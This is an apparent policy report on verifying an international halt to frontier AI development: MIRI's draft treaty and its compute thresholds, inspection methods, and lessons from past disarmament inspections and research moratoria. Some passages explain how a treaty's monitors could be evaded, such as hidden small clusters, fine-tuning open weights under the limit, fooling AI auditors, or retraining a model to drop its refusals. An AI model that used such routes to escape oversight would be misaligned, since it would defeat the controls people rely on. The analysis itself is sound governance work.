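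Intelligence agencies can look for signs of hiring, chip rentals and communications between researchers. They can also watch for researchers who suddenly stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing work on nuclear fission, and warned Stalin that the Americans were probably building a bomb. This method works less well for AI, because companies already keep much of their research secret.

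Known AI companies are easier to watch. Inspectors could work there full-time, as they have at every American commercial nuclear power plant since 1978. An AI system could screen a company's code and report only suspected violations, which would protect trade secrets. But inspectors would need to know that all the code went through the system and that nobody had tricked it. They could also test newly trained models, since an unexpectedly capable one might be a sign that someone had used a forbidden method.

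The legal ban might do more than any of these checks. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* guesses that the threat of punishment and the loss of investment and social approval would cut frontier research to 1–10% of its previous level. This guess is openly speculative, and it is much more plausible for companies and academics than for scientists whose own government has ordered them to break the rules.

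If AI systems do most of the research, fewer people will know about a secret project, and an operator can copy the systems to new machines. But closely monitoring an AI system raises fewer legal and moral objections than closely monitoring a person.

### How ready the methods are

In July 2025, Barnett and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) rated the technology behind many of these methods "high", "medium" or "low". A "high" rating means that no technical obstacles remain, and a "low" rating means that there is no working prototype.

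| Method | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Tracking chip shipments | High |
| Inspecting and continuously monitoring data centres | High |
| Limits at the data centre, including network limits | High |
| Gathering chips into declared data centres | Medium |
| On-chip checks of location and use | Low |
| Software that monitors what chips do | Low |
| Whistleblower channels | High |
| Espionage | High |
| Tracking key researchers | High |
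| Monitoring researchers' computers and activities | Medium |
| Auditors inside companies | Medium |
| AI systems as auditors | Low |

A method with a high rating may still fail. Espionage, for example, needs no new technology, but a spy may find nothing. The ratings also don't account for whether a government would admit foreign inspectors.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also from MIRI, sounds more pessimistic. It says that the vast majority of its methods need years of research first. The two assessments can be reconciled, because governments could start simple, intrusive checks almost immediately but could not yet verify a busy data centre's compliance remotely without exposing its secrets. The same paper notes that physical access can often substitute for missing technology.

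Koopmanschap and Barten, who work at the Existential Risk Observatory rather than MIRI, ask how small a cluster can become before each kind of control stops working. They think governments could keep control of declared chips and track new ones even if dangerous work needed far fewer chips than it does today, but that the search for hidden chips would fail first. Yet the eight proposals they compare focus more on controlling declared chips than on finding hidden ones. Their analysis covers only specialised AI chips, not gaming hardware, and does not consider legal or political obstacles.

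### The agreement that MIRI proposes

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at MIRI combines most of these methods. The United States and China would lead it through an Executive Council, which other countries could join later. A technical body would run the inspections and could adjust the limits quickly, but the United States or China could veto its decisions.

The rules for training depend on how much compute a run uses:

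| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | No approval needed |
| From 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve it, and it may use only methods on an approved list |
| More than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Banned, apart from exemptions for safe uses such as medical technology |
| More than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP of further training on a model that predates the treaty | Banned |

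DeepSeek's V3 took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train, so the upper limit would have ruled out a model that was already behind the frontier in 2025. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows at what point models become dangerous, and better methods would make models of the same size more capable. They call the numbers guesses that need further study.

Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared building. In 2025, 16 of these chips cost about $500,000, so the rule would affect few private individuals. At the speed the authors assume, 16 chips take about a week to reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and about two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely, much as cloud customers do now. If inspectors could not confirm that a cluster's work was permitted, the owner would have to switch it off.

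Each country would have 120 days to gather these clusters and register every chip in them. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors had supervised their destruction. The appendix on finding chips gives a slower schedule for the smallest sites. Authorities would monitor clusters of more than 10,000 chips on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, but would take up to two years to account for the rest.

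The treaty would restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. It would also restrict research on distributed training and better AI chips, because both would make an AI project easier to hide. Some restricted research could continue under supervision. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted.

A government that suspected another of cheating could demand an explanation, due within five days, and request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. If the Executive Council agreed, inspectors would have to get access to the site within 24 hours. Confirmed violations could lead to closer monitoring, confiscation of chips or sanctions.

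As a last resort, countries could take "protective actions", including cyberattacks, chip seizures and military strikes on data centres. These could also target countries that had never signed, and members would promise not to retaliate for measured actions. To leave, a country would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment.

### Where the agreement could fail

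Scher and colleagues admit that a secret government project, or a country outside it, could defeat the treaty, and that it is hard to predict how well their safeguards would work. A few researchers with ordinary computers might escape notice. A single invention could make the limits too loose without warning. By one estimate, the transformer alone saved as much compute as two years of normal progress. A completely different approach to AI might need so few chips that the rules on chips would hardly affect it.

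Scher and colleagues also chose to let chips remain in use, to preserve the benefits of existing AI and make countries more likely to accept the treaty. They accept the risk that a country that openly broke the treaty could start training quickly, whereas rebuilding a destroyed chip industry might take a decade or more. They concede that inspections could leak secrets and that an authoritarian government could misuse the controls, but they think unrestricted AI development would create a greater danger of authoritarian rule.

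Koopmanschap and Barten's findings suggest a more serious problem than these admissions do. Both are sympathetic critics who have helped write proposals for a treaty or pause. The treaty's threshold is 16 chips, but satellites can reliably detect only clusters of more than about 10,000. To find clusters between those sizes, inspectors would depend heavily on records and people. MIRI's best answer is that this gap should shrink if governments track every new chip, because hidden chips eventually wear out. But these chips typically last several years, and in that time better methods could make a small hidden stock much more useful.

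The threshold for declaring a cluster is also too high to enforce the limit on further training of existing models. A cluster of 16 chips would need two years to train a new model to the 10<sup>24</sup> limit, but it could reach the limit for further training in about ten weeks. Someone could therefore download an open-weight model and train it past that limit without owning a cluster large enough to declare. Lowering the threshold to eight chips would only double the time needed.

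Challenge inspections are politically weak because the Executive Council must approve each one by consensus. Its first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. By contrast, countries in the Chemical Weapons Convention have no right to refuse a challenge inspection, although none has ever requested one. Scher and colleagues rely partly on US and Chinese intelligence operations, and a refusal would arouse suspicion. But suspicion is weaker evidence than inspection findings, and the other government might have to rely on it when deciding whether to abandon the treaty.

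### What a clean inspection proves

Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival has a secret AI project. It sends inspectors, who find nothing. They had a 70% chance of finding a project if one existed, and they never report one that does not exist.

In 1,000 such cases, 200 would involve a project. The inspectors would find 140 of these and miss 60. They would also find nothing in the 800 cases without a project, which makes 860 clean reports in all. The chance that a clean report conceals a project is therefore 60 in 860, or about 7%. In general, if *p* is the original chance of a project and *d* is the chance of finding one that exists, the chance that remains is:

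*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)]

This is much better than 20%, but it would be zero only if the inspectors were certain to find any project that exists.

Suppose a first round of inspections produces 860 clean reports, but 60 of them are wrong because inspectors missed a project. If a second inspection had an independent 70% chance of finding each missed project, it would find 42 of them. Eighteen would remain among 818 clean reports, so the chance that a clean report was wrong would fall from 7% to about 2%. But if both teams used satellite images and all 60 projects were too small for satellites to see, the second team would find none of them. The chance would stay at 7% however many times they looked.

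Combining methods that fail for different reasons is better than repeating one. Satellites and electricity monitoring both miss small sites, so clean results from both are weaker evidence than they seem. A whistleblower might report a small site that neither could detect. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes six layers of checks so that a cheat who got past one would still have to get past the others.

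The remaining risk also adds up across countries. If ten countries each had a 2.2% chance of hiding a project after passing two independent inspections, the chance that at least one was doing so would be about 20%. Inspection results go out of date too, since a country can start a project the day after the inspectors leave.

These probabilities are invented, and no government could estimate its own so precisely. The result also depends heavily on how suspicious a government was to begin with. One that initially put the chance of a project at 50% would still put it at 23% after one clean inspection, so two governments could read the same report and disagree about whether to stay in the treaty.

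### If dangerous models already exist

MIRI's plan mainly aims to prevent the training of new models. Once a model is dangerous to run, inspectors also have to police inference. When Scher and colleagues drafted the treaty, existing models did not seem clearly able to do much to advance the creation of superintelligence, but AI's growing role in research suggests that policing training alone may not be enough for long.

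The threshold of 16 chips would do little to prevent inference. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, so the largest cluster the treaty leaves unmonitored could run a leading model, even though it would need years to train a much smaller one. Network limits would not help either, since they are meant to let inference continue.

Inspectors would need to know which model was running on declared chips and what people were using it for. They could allow only approved models, or use another AI system to screen requests and answers. Companies already screen for some misuse, such as requests for help with biological weapons. But a request to fix software may look the same whether it serves a hospital or a banned AI project. Close screening would also expose the private work of doctors, lawyers and armed forces unless the system reported only violations.

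Developers could also train models to refuse to help with forbidden research. Barnett and colleagues give a high readiness rating to writing a rule for models to follow, but making a model follow it reliably is harder. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes this as probably feasible for current models after a few years of work, but possibly extremely difficult for more capable ones. Someone with the weights could also retrain the model to stop refusing.

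Inspectors have the best chance of confirming that development has stopped if the weights have never left a secure data centre, because they can focus on guarding and monitoring that site. If copies have spread, they have to search for much smaller clusters. If this cut their chance of finding a secret project from 70% to 20%, an inspection that found nothing would lower the government's estimate of the probability that one exists only from 20% to about 17%. Switching off every declared data centre would remove the need to check what those chips were doing, but it would not stop a hidden server from running a stolen model.

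## What inspectors learned from ended weapons programmes

Nobody has yet inspected a halted AI project, but inspectors have tried to confirm the end of several secret weapons programmes. They usually began with a declaration, in which the government listed what it had. A declaration can be correct, meaning that everything on the list is accurate, without being complete. Inspectors can check correctness by visiting the listed places and measuring what is there, but to check completeness they have to search for things that may not exist, without being told where to look.

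Until 1991 the IAEA mostly checked whether governments' declarations were correct. Its inspectors visited declared nuclear sites and made sure that no uranium or plutonium was missing. Iraq passed these inspections while secretly working on a bomb. PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards* recounts how events in Iraq, South Africa and North Korea led to the Additional Protocol. States that sign this voluntary agreement let the IAEA ask more questions and visit suspicious undeclared sites.

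### South Africa

South Africa began secret research on nuclear explosives in 1971, officially for mining, and turned to weapons in 1974. By November 1989 it had six complete bombs and parts of a seventh. The bombs were simple devices that fired one piece of highly enriched uranium into another. F. W. de Klerk ended the programme soon after becoming president. The war in Angola was winding down, the Cold War was ending, and he wanted to end the country's isolation. He may also have wanted to keep the bombs from the black-majority government likely to follow his own.

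Workers took South Africa's bombs apart in secret, and by 6 September 1991 they had melted down all the uranium and returned it to the state's Atomic Energy Corporation. Ten days later the country concluded an inspection agreement with the IAEA. It declared the uranium without explaining what it had been for, and the agreement did not require an explanation.

IAEA inspectors then spent most of a year checking whether the declaration was complete. The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) reported no evidence that anything was missing. The inspectors had visited Vastrap, a military site in the Kalahari Desert, where they saw a metal shed with a concrete floor and found no evidence of nuclear tests. No nuclear test had taken place there, but their report does not mention the two test shafts that South Africa had dug at the site in the 1970s. Some inspectors privately suspected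 a weapons programme, because few countries without one own a large stock of weapon-grade uranium metal.

President F. W. de Klerk disclosed South Africa's former nuclear weapons programme on 24 March 1993. Officials had destroyed most of the secret documents by the previous day, so the IAEA had to confirm, largely without the bomb designs, that South Africa had destroyed weapons the agency had never seen.

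The uranium was easier to check. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that bombs need. An enrichment plant separates natural uranium into a small product that is rich in uranium-235 and a large quantity of depleted uranium that contains little of it. The process does not create or destroy any uranium-235, so the two sides of this equation should match:

uranium-235 fed in = uranium-235 in the product + uranium-235 in the depleted uranium + losses

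If the uranium figures for an enrichment plant don't balance, the plant may have made more enriched uranium than its owner has declared. In 1992 inspectors found this problem at South Africa's two enrichment plants. The likely reason was innocent, in that managers had measured the enriched uranium carefully but had taken less care over the depleted uranium, which was worth little. If a plant has produced 500 tonnes of depleted uranium and its measurements of the uranium-235 content are off by 0.01 percentage points, the error is 50 kilograms of uranium-235, about as much as one South African bomb contained.

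To check how much highly enriched uranium South Africa had made for its bombs, inspectors read thousands of operating records from the plant that produced it. The records showed when the plant had run, when it had broken down and, from 1980, how much electricity it had used. Technical reports explained chemical losses peculiar to the plant's process. The inspectors were lucky that many of these documents went back to the mid-1970s, because the rules required South Africa to keep records for only five years. They concluded in the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) that the plant's possible output was consistent with the amount South Africa had declared.

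The inspectors in South Africa had less evidence about the bombs themselves. Logbooks from the bombs' construction survived, and the identification numbers on the remaining parts matched those in the logbooks. But South Africa had kept no records of how it dismantled its first device, which it had built for a demonstration test, or of how much natural and depleted uranium it had used in experiments. The IAEA team also recommended destroying the remaining sensitive drawings and parts, and keeping the archive records for only three more months. This made it harder to copy the bomb and to check the team's work.

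In *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, Kelley (2023) recalls that he was the only vetted weapons engineer on the IAEA's staff. He spent about 30 days in the field on the South African bombs, while his colleagues spent hundreds of days on the uranium. South Africa let inspectors into every site they asked to see, but it would not identify its foreign suppliers, who might have faced prosecution for breaking sanctions.

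The main facts were clear within six months. But the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* notes that the IAEA did not formally conclude that South Africa had no undeclared nuclear material until its statement for 2010. According to South African History Online, some independent researchers still doubt that the government disclosed all its uranium production and foreign help. Kelley writes that the IAEA lost its records of the daily inspections in the late 1990s, found some of them in 2008 and shredded them, so researchers would have trouble settling the question from the agency's files.

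### Iraq

Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran and its own Kurdish population in the 1980s, and it was also developing biological and nuclear weapons. By the 1991 Gulf War, it had filled munitions with botulinum toxin, anthrax and aflatoxin, according to the Iraq Survey Group (2004). After Iraq lost that war, the UN Security Council ordered it to give up all these programmes and let inspectors go anywhere. A new body, UNSCOM, was responsible for chemical and biological weapons and missiles, and the IAEA was responsible for the nuclear work.

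Iraq's first nuclear declaration was a few paragraphs long and listed only what the IAEA already knew about. In the summer of 1991, as inspectors began to find hidden equipment, Iraq secretly destroyed most of its remaining banned weapons to get rid of the evidence without admitting how much there had been. The Iraq Survey Group judged that Iraq had destroyed nearly all its chemical weapons by the end of that year, most of them in July. In March 1992 Iraq admitted destroying some missiles and chemical munitions, but it went on concealing its biological programme.

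From then on, Iraq's claim that it had no significant stocks of these weapons was largely true, but Iraq could not prove it. Inspectors could count some of the weapons from fragments dug up at the destruction sites, but they could not measure liquid poured into the desert. Years later, UNSCOM still could not account for 550 shells filled with mustard agent, about 16,000 empty munitions and some 4,000 tons of chemical ingredients. A missing shell might have been a clerical error or a hidden weapon, and Iraq's earlier lies encouraged people to assume it was hidden.

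Suppliers' records helped expose Iraq's biological weapons programme. Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, the food in which laboratories grow bacteria, although its hospitals needed less than 200 kilograms a year. UNSCOM could not find about 17 tonnes of it. In July 1995 Iraq admitted producing biological agents. The next month Hussein Kamel, the president's son-in-law and former head of the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan, and Iraq admitted that it had also put the agents into weapons.

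The nuclear inspectors made faster progress. In September 1991 they raided two office buildings, seized thousands of documents, and sat in a car park for several days until Iraqi officials let them leave with the papers. Less secret files were also useful. The programme's safety department had arranged firefighting for every site, so its reports helped inspectors map the whole organisation. Kelley, who took part, estimates that the nuclear inspections took about 3,000 person-days in the field between 1991 and 1995, not counting a large support staff.

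He also admits mistakes. Fearing that their mandate might soon end, the inspectors blew up buildings and equipment before studying them. When they later asked about one of the buildings, Iraqi officials replied, "you must have known if you blew it up". UNSCOM also let some missile inspectors plant listening devices that had nothing to do with their mandate. Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying, and this damaged UNSCOM's reputation so badly that the UN replaced it.

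Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and did not return until November 2002. By then Iraq was trying to avoid an invasion and gave the nuclear team almost everything it asked for. The team copied the hard drives of trading companies and traced the purchases that American officials had called suspicious. It found that aluminium tubes supposedly meant for uranium centrifuges were for rockets and that some magnets were for loudspeakers, but the United States and its allies still invaded in March 2003.

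The Iraq Survey Group, a team of 1,400 according to The Black Vault, then searched the country for 16 months. Unlike ordinary inspectors, it had the support of an occupying army and access to former officials in custody. It concluded that Iraq had no chemical or biological weapons when it was invaded and had not been trying to restart its nuclear programme. Its head, Charles Duelfer, still told the US Senate that he could not rule out a slim possibility of hidden leftovers, according to RFE/RL. Searchers had found a few old chemical munitions that had escaped destruction in 1991 or survived it damaged.

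Kelley says that by 2002 Iraq was doing all it could to show that it had no nuclear programme. He disputes the common explanation that the world remained unconvinced because Saddam Hussein deliberately kept his rivals guessing to deter Iran. Kelley is defending his own team's work, but the Iraq Survey Group confirmed nearly all of the team's findings. The doubts about chemical and biological weapons had a better basis, because Iraq had destroyed so much of the evidence. In the nuclear case, the inspectors had good evidence by 2003, but the governments that had decided on war did not accept it.

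### Libya and the Khan network

Libya tried to buy a nuclear weapons programme. Its supplier was Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer who had worked for a Dutch company in the 1970s and taken designs for uranium centrifuges home. After helping Pakistan build its bomb, he sold the technology abroad through companies and middlemen in several countries. His customers included Iran and North Korea. Libya ordered about 10,000 centrifuges and uranium gas to feed them, and received drawings and instructions for making a bomb. Libya had assembled only a few of the centrifuges by the time the programme ended.

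In October 2003 Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Muammar Gaddafi, the country's ruler, renounced his nuclear and chemical weapons that December. Kelley thinks the invasion of Iraq persuaded him. But Martin Indyk, a former American diplomat, says Libya had offered to give up its weapons programmes in secret talks in 1999, when it mainly wanted an end to sanctions. Both explanations could be true, and the seized ship must also have made the nuclear programme harder to deny.

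The United States removed Libya's equipment quickly. Its aircraft carried about 25 tonnes of documents and parts to Tennessee in January 2004, and more than 1,000 further centrifuge and missile parts followed in March. Two weapons engineers, one of them Kelley, spent about 30 person-days checking whether Libya had started to build a bomb. They used the drawings to work out what machines and explosives Libya would have needed, then visited about 20 sites where it might have had them. They found that Libya's claim never to have begun this work was largely true.

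Exposing the network probably mattered more than removing the centrifuges. Libya's evidence helped investigators identify suppliers, and in February 2004 Khan confessed on Pakistani television. A company in Malaysia had made many of the parts. The IAEA had missed the company because it handled no nuclear material, only ordinary metal, and Malaysian customs officers had no training in recognising centrifuge components.

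The inspectors had one day to study the bomb drawings before the United States and Britain took charge of them. The IAEA did not want to keep them, because it had nowhere secure enough. Kelley called the question of whether Libya had handed over its only copies "impossible to answer". Even if it had, Khan's network could have kept a copy of what it supplied. Investigators later found digital bomb designs on computers belonging to the Tinners, a Swiss family of engineers who had worked for Khan. Some were for a smaller and more advanced weapon than Libya's. The Swiss government destroyed files from the case, but nobody could establish how many other people had copies.

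Libya's chemical weapons declaration was incomplete. After rebels overthrew Gaddafi in 2011, the new government reported several hundred artillery shells filled with mustard agent that he had never declared. Other governments had cited Libya as a model of disarmament for seven years. Libya had also stopped cooperating with the nuclear inspectors soon after sanctions ended, because it already had what it wanted.

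Gaddafi died in the 2011 revolt, which NATO supported. North Korean officials have since cited his fate as a reason not to disarm. Whether or not nuclear weapons would have saved him, other rulers have noticed that the governments that welcomed his disarmament later helped overthrow him.

### The Soviet biological programme

The Soviet Union joined the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans biological weapons, and then greatly expanded its programme to make them. Much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make vaccines and medicines and did make some. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, says that it employed more than 30,000 people. They worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox, and built factories that could have produced anthrax by the ton in wartime.

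The treaty did not provide for inspections. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. American intelligence agencies suspected a leak, but several respected scientists outside government found the official story plausible, and for more than a decade nobody could prove it false.

Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the size and purpose of the programme. His account persuaded the British and American governments to press the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. In January 1991 experts from both countries visited four Biopreparat sites. They saw chambers for testing germs in explosions and equipment much larger than the supposed vaccine research needed, while their hosts denied everything. Alibek, who had helped to organise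 the deception, moved to the United States in 1992 and confirmed Pasechnik's account in much more detail.

Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the Soviet biological weapons programme had existed and banned it. He needed Western help and had no reason to defend a secret he had inherited. Russia, Britain and the United States agreed that September to inspect one another's sites, but the visits ended in the mid-1990s without outsiders ever entering Russia's main military laboratories. In Kazakhstan, independent since 1991, American specialists helped dismantle a huge anthrax factory. Soviet workers had soaked a large stock of anthrax in bleach and buried it on an island in the Aral Sea. American scientists who tested the soil years later found some spores still alive.

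The American government still said in 2024 that Russia had an offensive biological programme, which Russia denies. Outsiders cannot settle the matter by counting stocks of bacteria or fermenters, because a laboratory can grow a large quantity of bacteria from a tiny sample and can use the same fermenters to make vaccines.

### What insiders can reveal

In Taiwan, an insider helped end a programme before it produced a bomb. American pressure had already made Taiwan give up suspicious nuclear work in the 1970s, but some of it later resumed. Chang Hsien-yi, the deputy director of the institute involved, was secretly working for the CIA. After he left for the United States in January 1988, American officials used his evidence to make Taiwan shut down a reactor that could have supplied plutonium.

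Defectors like Chang and Pasechnik can explain what a project is for, which inspectors often cannot tell from the equipment. But defectors can also lie. An Iraqi whom intelligence agencies called Curveball described mobile germ-weapon factories that did not exist, and the United States used his story to argue for war. Another defector, Hussein Kamel, told UNSCOM in 1995 that Iraq had destroyed all its banned weapons, which was close to the truth. The inspectors had good reason to want physical evidence rather than take his word for it, but Iraq had destroyed that evidence when it destroyed the weapons.

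### What separated the cases

| | South Africa | Iraq | Libya | Soviet Union and Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | Nearly full after March 1993 | Hostile at first, good by 2002 | Good until sanctions ended | Brief and partial |
| Records | Good for uranium, poor for bombs | Many, but few of the secret destruction | Few | Mostly still secret |
| Material that inspectors could measure | Uranium | Uranium; chemical and biological agents only roughly | Uranium and centrifuge parts | Almost none |
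| Access to staff | Wide | Promised, often obstructed | Through official hosts | Supervised visits and defectors |
| Destruction with outsiders present | Only of some remaining items | Much of it, but not in summer 1991 | The equipment left under American control | In Kazakhstan, not at Russian military sites |

South Africa and Iraq both destroyed weapons without witnesses, yet most governments soon believed South Africa. It had come forward voluntarily and had no powerful enemy looking for a reason to attack it. It also still had the uranium, which inspectors could weigh and check against the plant's records. A missing bomb would have left a gap of around 50 kilograms. Iraq's anthrax and mustard agent were gone, so inspectors would have struggled to tell whether Iraq was being honest about pouring them away.

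Cooperation helped most when inspectors had something to measure. South Africa's officials were as helpful in 1993 about their records as about their uranium, but they could not produce papers that no longer existed. Iraq's later cooperation could not fully make up for the evidence it had destroyed in 1991. In all these countries, many experts kept their skills, and the Iraq Survey Group judged that Iraq still had the knowledge and equipment for biological weapons research in 2003. Inspectors could at best confirm that the programmes had stopped, and they could not rule out a restart.

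### What an AI project would leave behind

A halted AI project would leave inspectors better records than most of these programmes did. Computers automatically log each job and how long it ran, and inspectors can count the chips. Electricity bills and suppliers' sales records would provide evidence from outside the company, as imports of growth medium did in Iraq. Most of the staff would be civilians with friends at rival companies, so they would probably find it easier to speak out than Pasechnik did.

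Inspectors could also try to account for all the compute, as they did for South Africa's uranium. The number of chips multiplied by the hours they ran should equal the chip-hours in the job records plus idle time. Small errors would matter here too, because in a data centre with 32,000 chips, 1% of a year's running time is about 2.8 million chip-hours, roughly what DeepSeek needed for the final training run of its V3 model.

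A complete account of chip-hours would prove less than a complete account of uranium. Uranium in the declared store cannot also be in a hidden bomb. Chip-hours are gone once used, but the weights they produce can be copied, so accounting for every chip-hour would not rule out a hidden copy. The weights resemble Khan's drawings in this respect, except that someone who obtained the drawings still had to enrich uranium and build the bomb, whereas the weights are ready to run.

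AI presents the same main difficulties as the Soviet biological programme: the same people and equipment can do both permitted and forbidden work, and one stolen copy is enough to start again. A large AI project is easier to find than a germ laboratory, though, because of the chips it uses.

A government that wanted others to believe it had halted a project would therefore need to start collecting evidence before it deleted anything. Kelley's first lesson from the three nuclear cases is not to destroy evidence until somebody has analysed it thoroughly. However, training logs and code may contain instructions for rebuilding the model, just as South Africa's archive contained instructions for building a bomb. Destroying these records would make the knowledge harder to steal, but it would also weaken the government's proof that it had stopped.

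The way nuclear inspectors copied Iraqi hard drives in 2003 suggests a partial solution. French specialists made two exact copies of each drive and computed a digital fingerprint that would change if anyone altered a single bit. The inspectors took one copy and left the other with Iraq under seal, so each side could detect tampering by the other. An AI company could make similar sealed copies of its logs and let inspectors examine them at a secure site. The fingerprint would show only that nobody had changed the logs since they were copied. To detect earlier falsification, inspectors would have to compare the logs with the company's electricity bills, its chips and what its staff remember.

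## Research moratoria and what ended them

The weapons programmes that inspectors examined were secret, and few outsiders could have repeated the work. Scientists have also stopped research that many laboratories already knew how to do. Three of these pauses lasted between seven months and a little over three years before work resumed. In a fourth case, most scientists still refrain from editing human embryos to make babies, although one did so in 2018 and companies now want to.

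### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA joins genes from different organisms. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that can cause tumours in animals, into *E. coli*, a common laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. When Mertz described her plan on a summer course, one of the teachers, Robert Pollack, worried that the altered bacteria might harm people. Berg agreed to wait because he could not be certain his staff were safe, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

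Other scientists carried on, and in 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues put a gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*, where it worked. In July 1974, Berg and ten others, including Cohen and Boyer, published a letter asking everyone to suspend the most worrying experiments. These used animal tumour viruses or made bacteria more toxic or more drug-resistant, as Time's *Doomsday* explains. Other work with recombinant DNA could continue.

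The letter had no legal force, and nobody inspected laboratories. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, says that everyone complied. That is plausible, because the field was small and publishing a forbidden experiment would have revealed the violation. Scientists also lost fairly little by complying, since the wait lasted only seven months.

The moratorium ended in February 1975, when about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California, with lawyers and 16 journalists present. The scientists had few data on the risks. They decided, despite some prominent objections, that the research should resume under strict guidelines. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued these in July 1976. The guidelines assigned each type of experiment a level of physical protection, from ordinary good practice to airlocks and showers,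 and a type of bacterium. For some work, scientists had to use a strain so weak that only about one cell in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. The NIH paid for most of the research, so it could withhold money from scientists who broke the guidelines.

Commercial interest was already growing. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic method in November 1974, during the moratorium, and Boyer co-founded Genentech in 1976. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) recounts how a team from a leading laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the new guidelines in the race to clone the insulin gene by using a carrier for the gene that the NIH had not yet certified. Nobody was harmed, but the breach came soon after a valuable product was within reach.

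Recombinant DNA research turned out to be much safer than many had feared. By 2004 scientists had done hundreds of millions of experiments without any documented hazard to public health, and the NIH had long since relaxed its guidelines. Because the research proved safe, nobody knows whether the same scientists would have given it up for good if it had been dangerous. Berg doubted that another Asilomar could settle newer disputes. In 1974 the scientists raised the alarm themselves and agreed on an answer before any lasting opposition had formed, whereas later controversies involved economic self-interest and deep disagreements about values, both of which are common in AI.

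### Gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function experiments give a microbe new abilities. Two groups made headlines in 2012 for altering the bird flu virus H5N1 so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Researchers then suspended such work for about a year, according to Akst's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*. In 2014, a series of safety lapses at American government laboratories revived concern about such experiments.

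That October the US government paused new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or contagious in mammals. The health department, HHS, said the pause would last until the government adopted a new policy after broad deliberation. Officials expected this to take a year, but it took more than three.

The pause applied only to federal funding. HHS said that existing work under government contracts had stopped, while researchers with grants were under a voluntary pause. Private funders and other governments could keep funding the research, and no other major funder is known to have adopted a matching pause.

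Officials had to predict what an experiment would produce. At the NIH, each project went from a programme officer to an internal committee, then to the office of the infectious-disease institute's director, and finally to the head of the NIH. In November 2014 this process covered about 18 projects, according to the *Meeting Minutes* (2014) of the NSABB, a federal biosecurity board. An internal board at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had decided that none of the agency's own projects fell under the pause. The Department of Agriculture reached the same conclusion about its bird flu research in poultry.

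Some of the first stop orders went too far. GBH's *Scientists Fight For Superbug Research As U.S. Pauses Funding* (2014) reports that the flu researcher Stacey Schultz-Cherry received one covering surveillance of viruses already in circulation. The NIH later sent letters of clarification. It could also make exceptions for urgent public health needs, such as developing animals in which to test treatments for MERS. When the pause ended, NIH director Francis Collins said it had stopped 21 projects, ten of which were allowed to resume under exceptions.

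Officials may also have allowed work they should have stopped. In 2016 NIH grant managers flagged plans by the nonprofit EcoHealth Alliance for coronavirus experiments with the Wuhan Institute of Virology. The NIH decided that the pause did not apply, relying largely on EcoHealth's own assurances, according to *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, by the campaign group U.S. Right to Know. The NIH maintains that the work did not meet its definition. But the dispute shows that a pause can depend heavily on what researchers expect, or say they expect, from their own experiments.

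The NIH lifted the pause in December 2017 and added a stage of review for risky proposals, according to The Verge's *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding* (2017). The stated condition for lifting it had been met, but the argument continued, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered a new pause while officials wrote a stricter policy. The first pause involved only about twenty projects and one main funder, and officials still struggled to decide what to stop. A pause on AI research would involve thousands of projects, many of them inside private companies.

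### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

During the 1950s, radioactive fallout from nuclear tests alarmed the public. On 31 March 1958, just after finishing its largest series of tests so far, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing. This put political pressure on Washington, according to the National Security Archive. The United States and Britain completed their own planned tests first, and by early November all three countries had stopped.

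The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union each promised not to test nuclear weapons while they negotiated a treaty. At the end of 1959, President Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, though he said it would give notice first. France had made no promise and exploded its first bomb in February 1960.

Without inspectors, each side relied on instruments that could detect distant explosions. According to State Department records, an American working group thought in 1958 that, with an agreed detection network, the Soviet Union could not improve its weapons much through secret tests without a serious risk of discovery, except for weapons of small yield. The governments never built that network. Meanwhile, Los Alamos secretly carried out about 35 safety experiments with nuclear reactions too weak for anyone abroad to notice, which Eisenhower's government did not count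 as tests.

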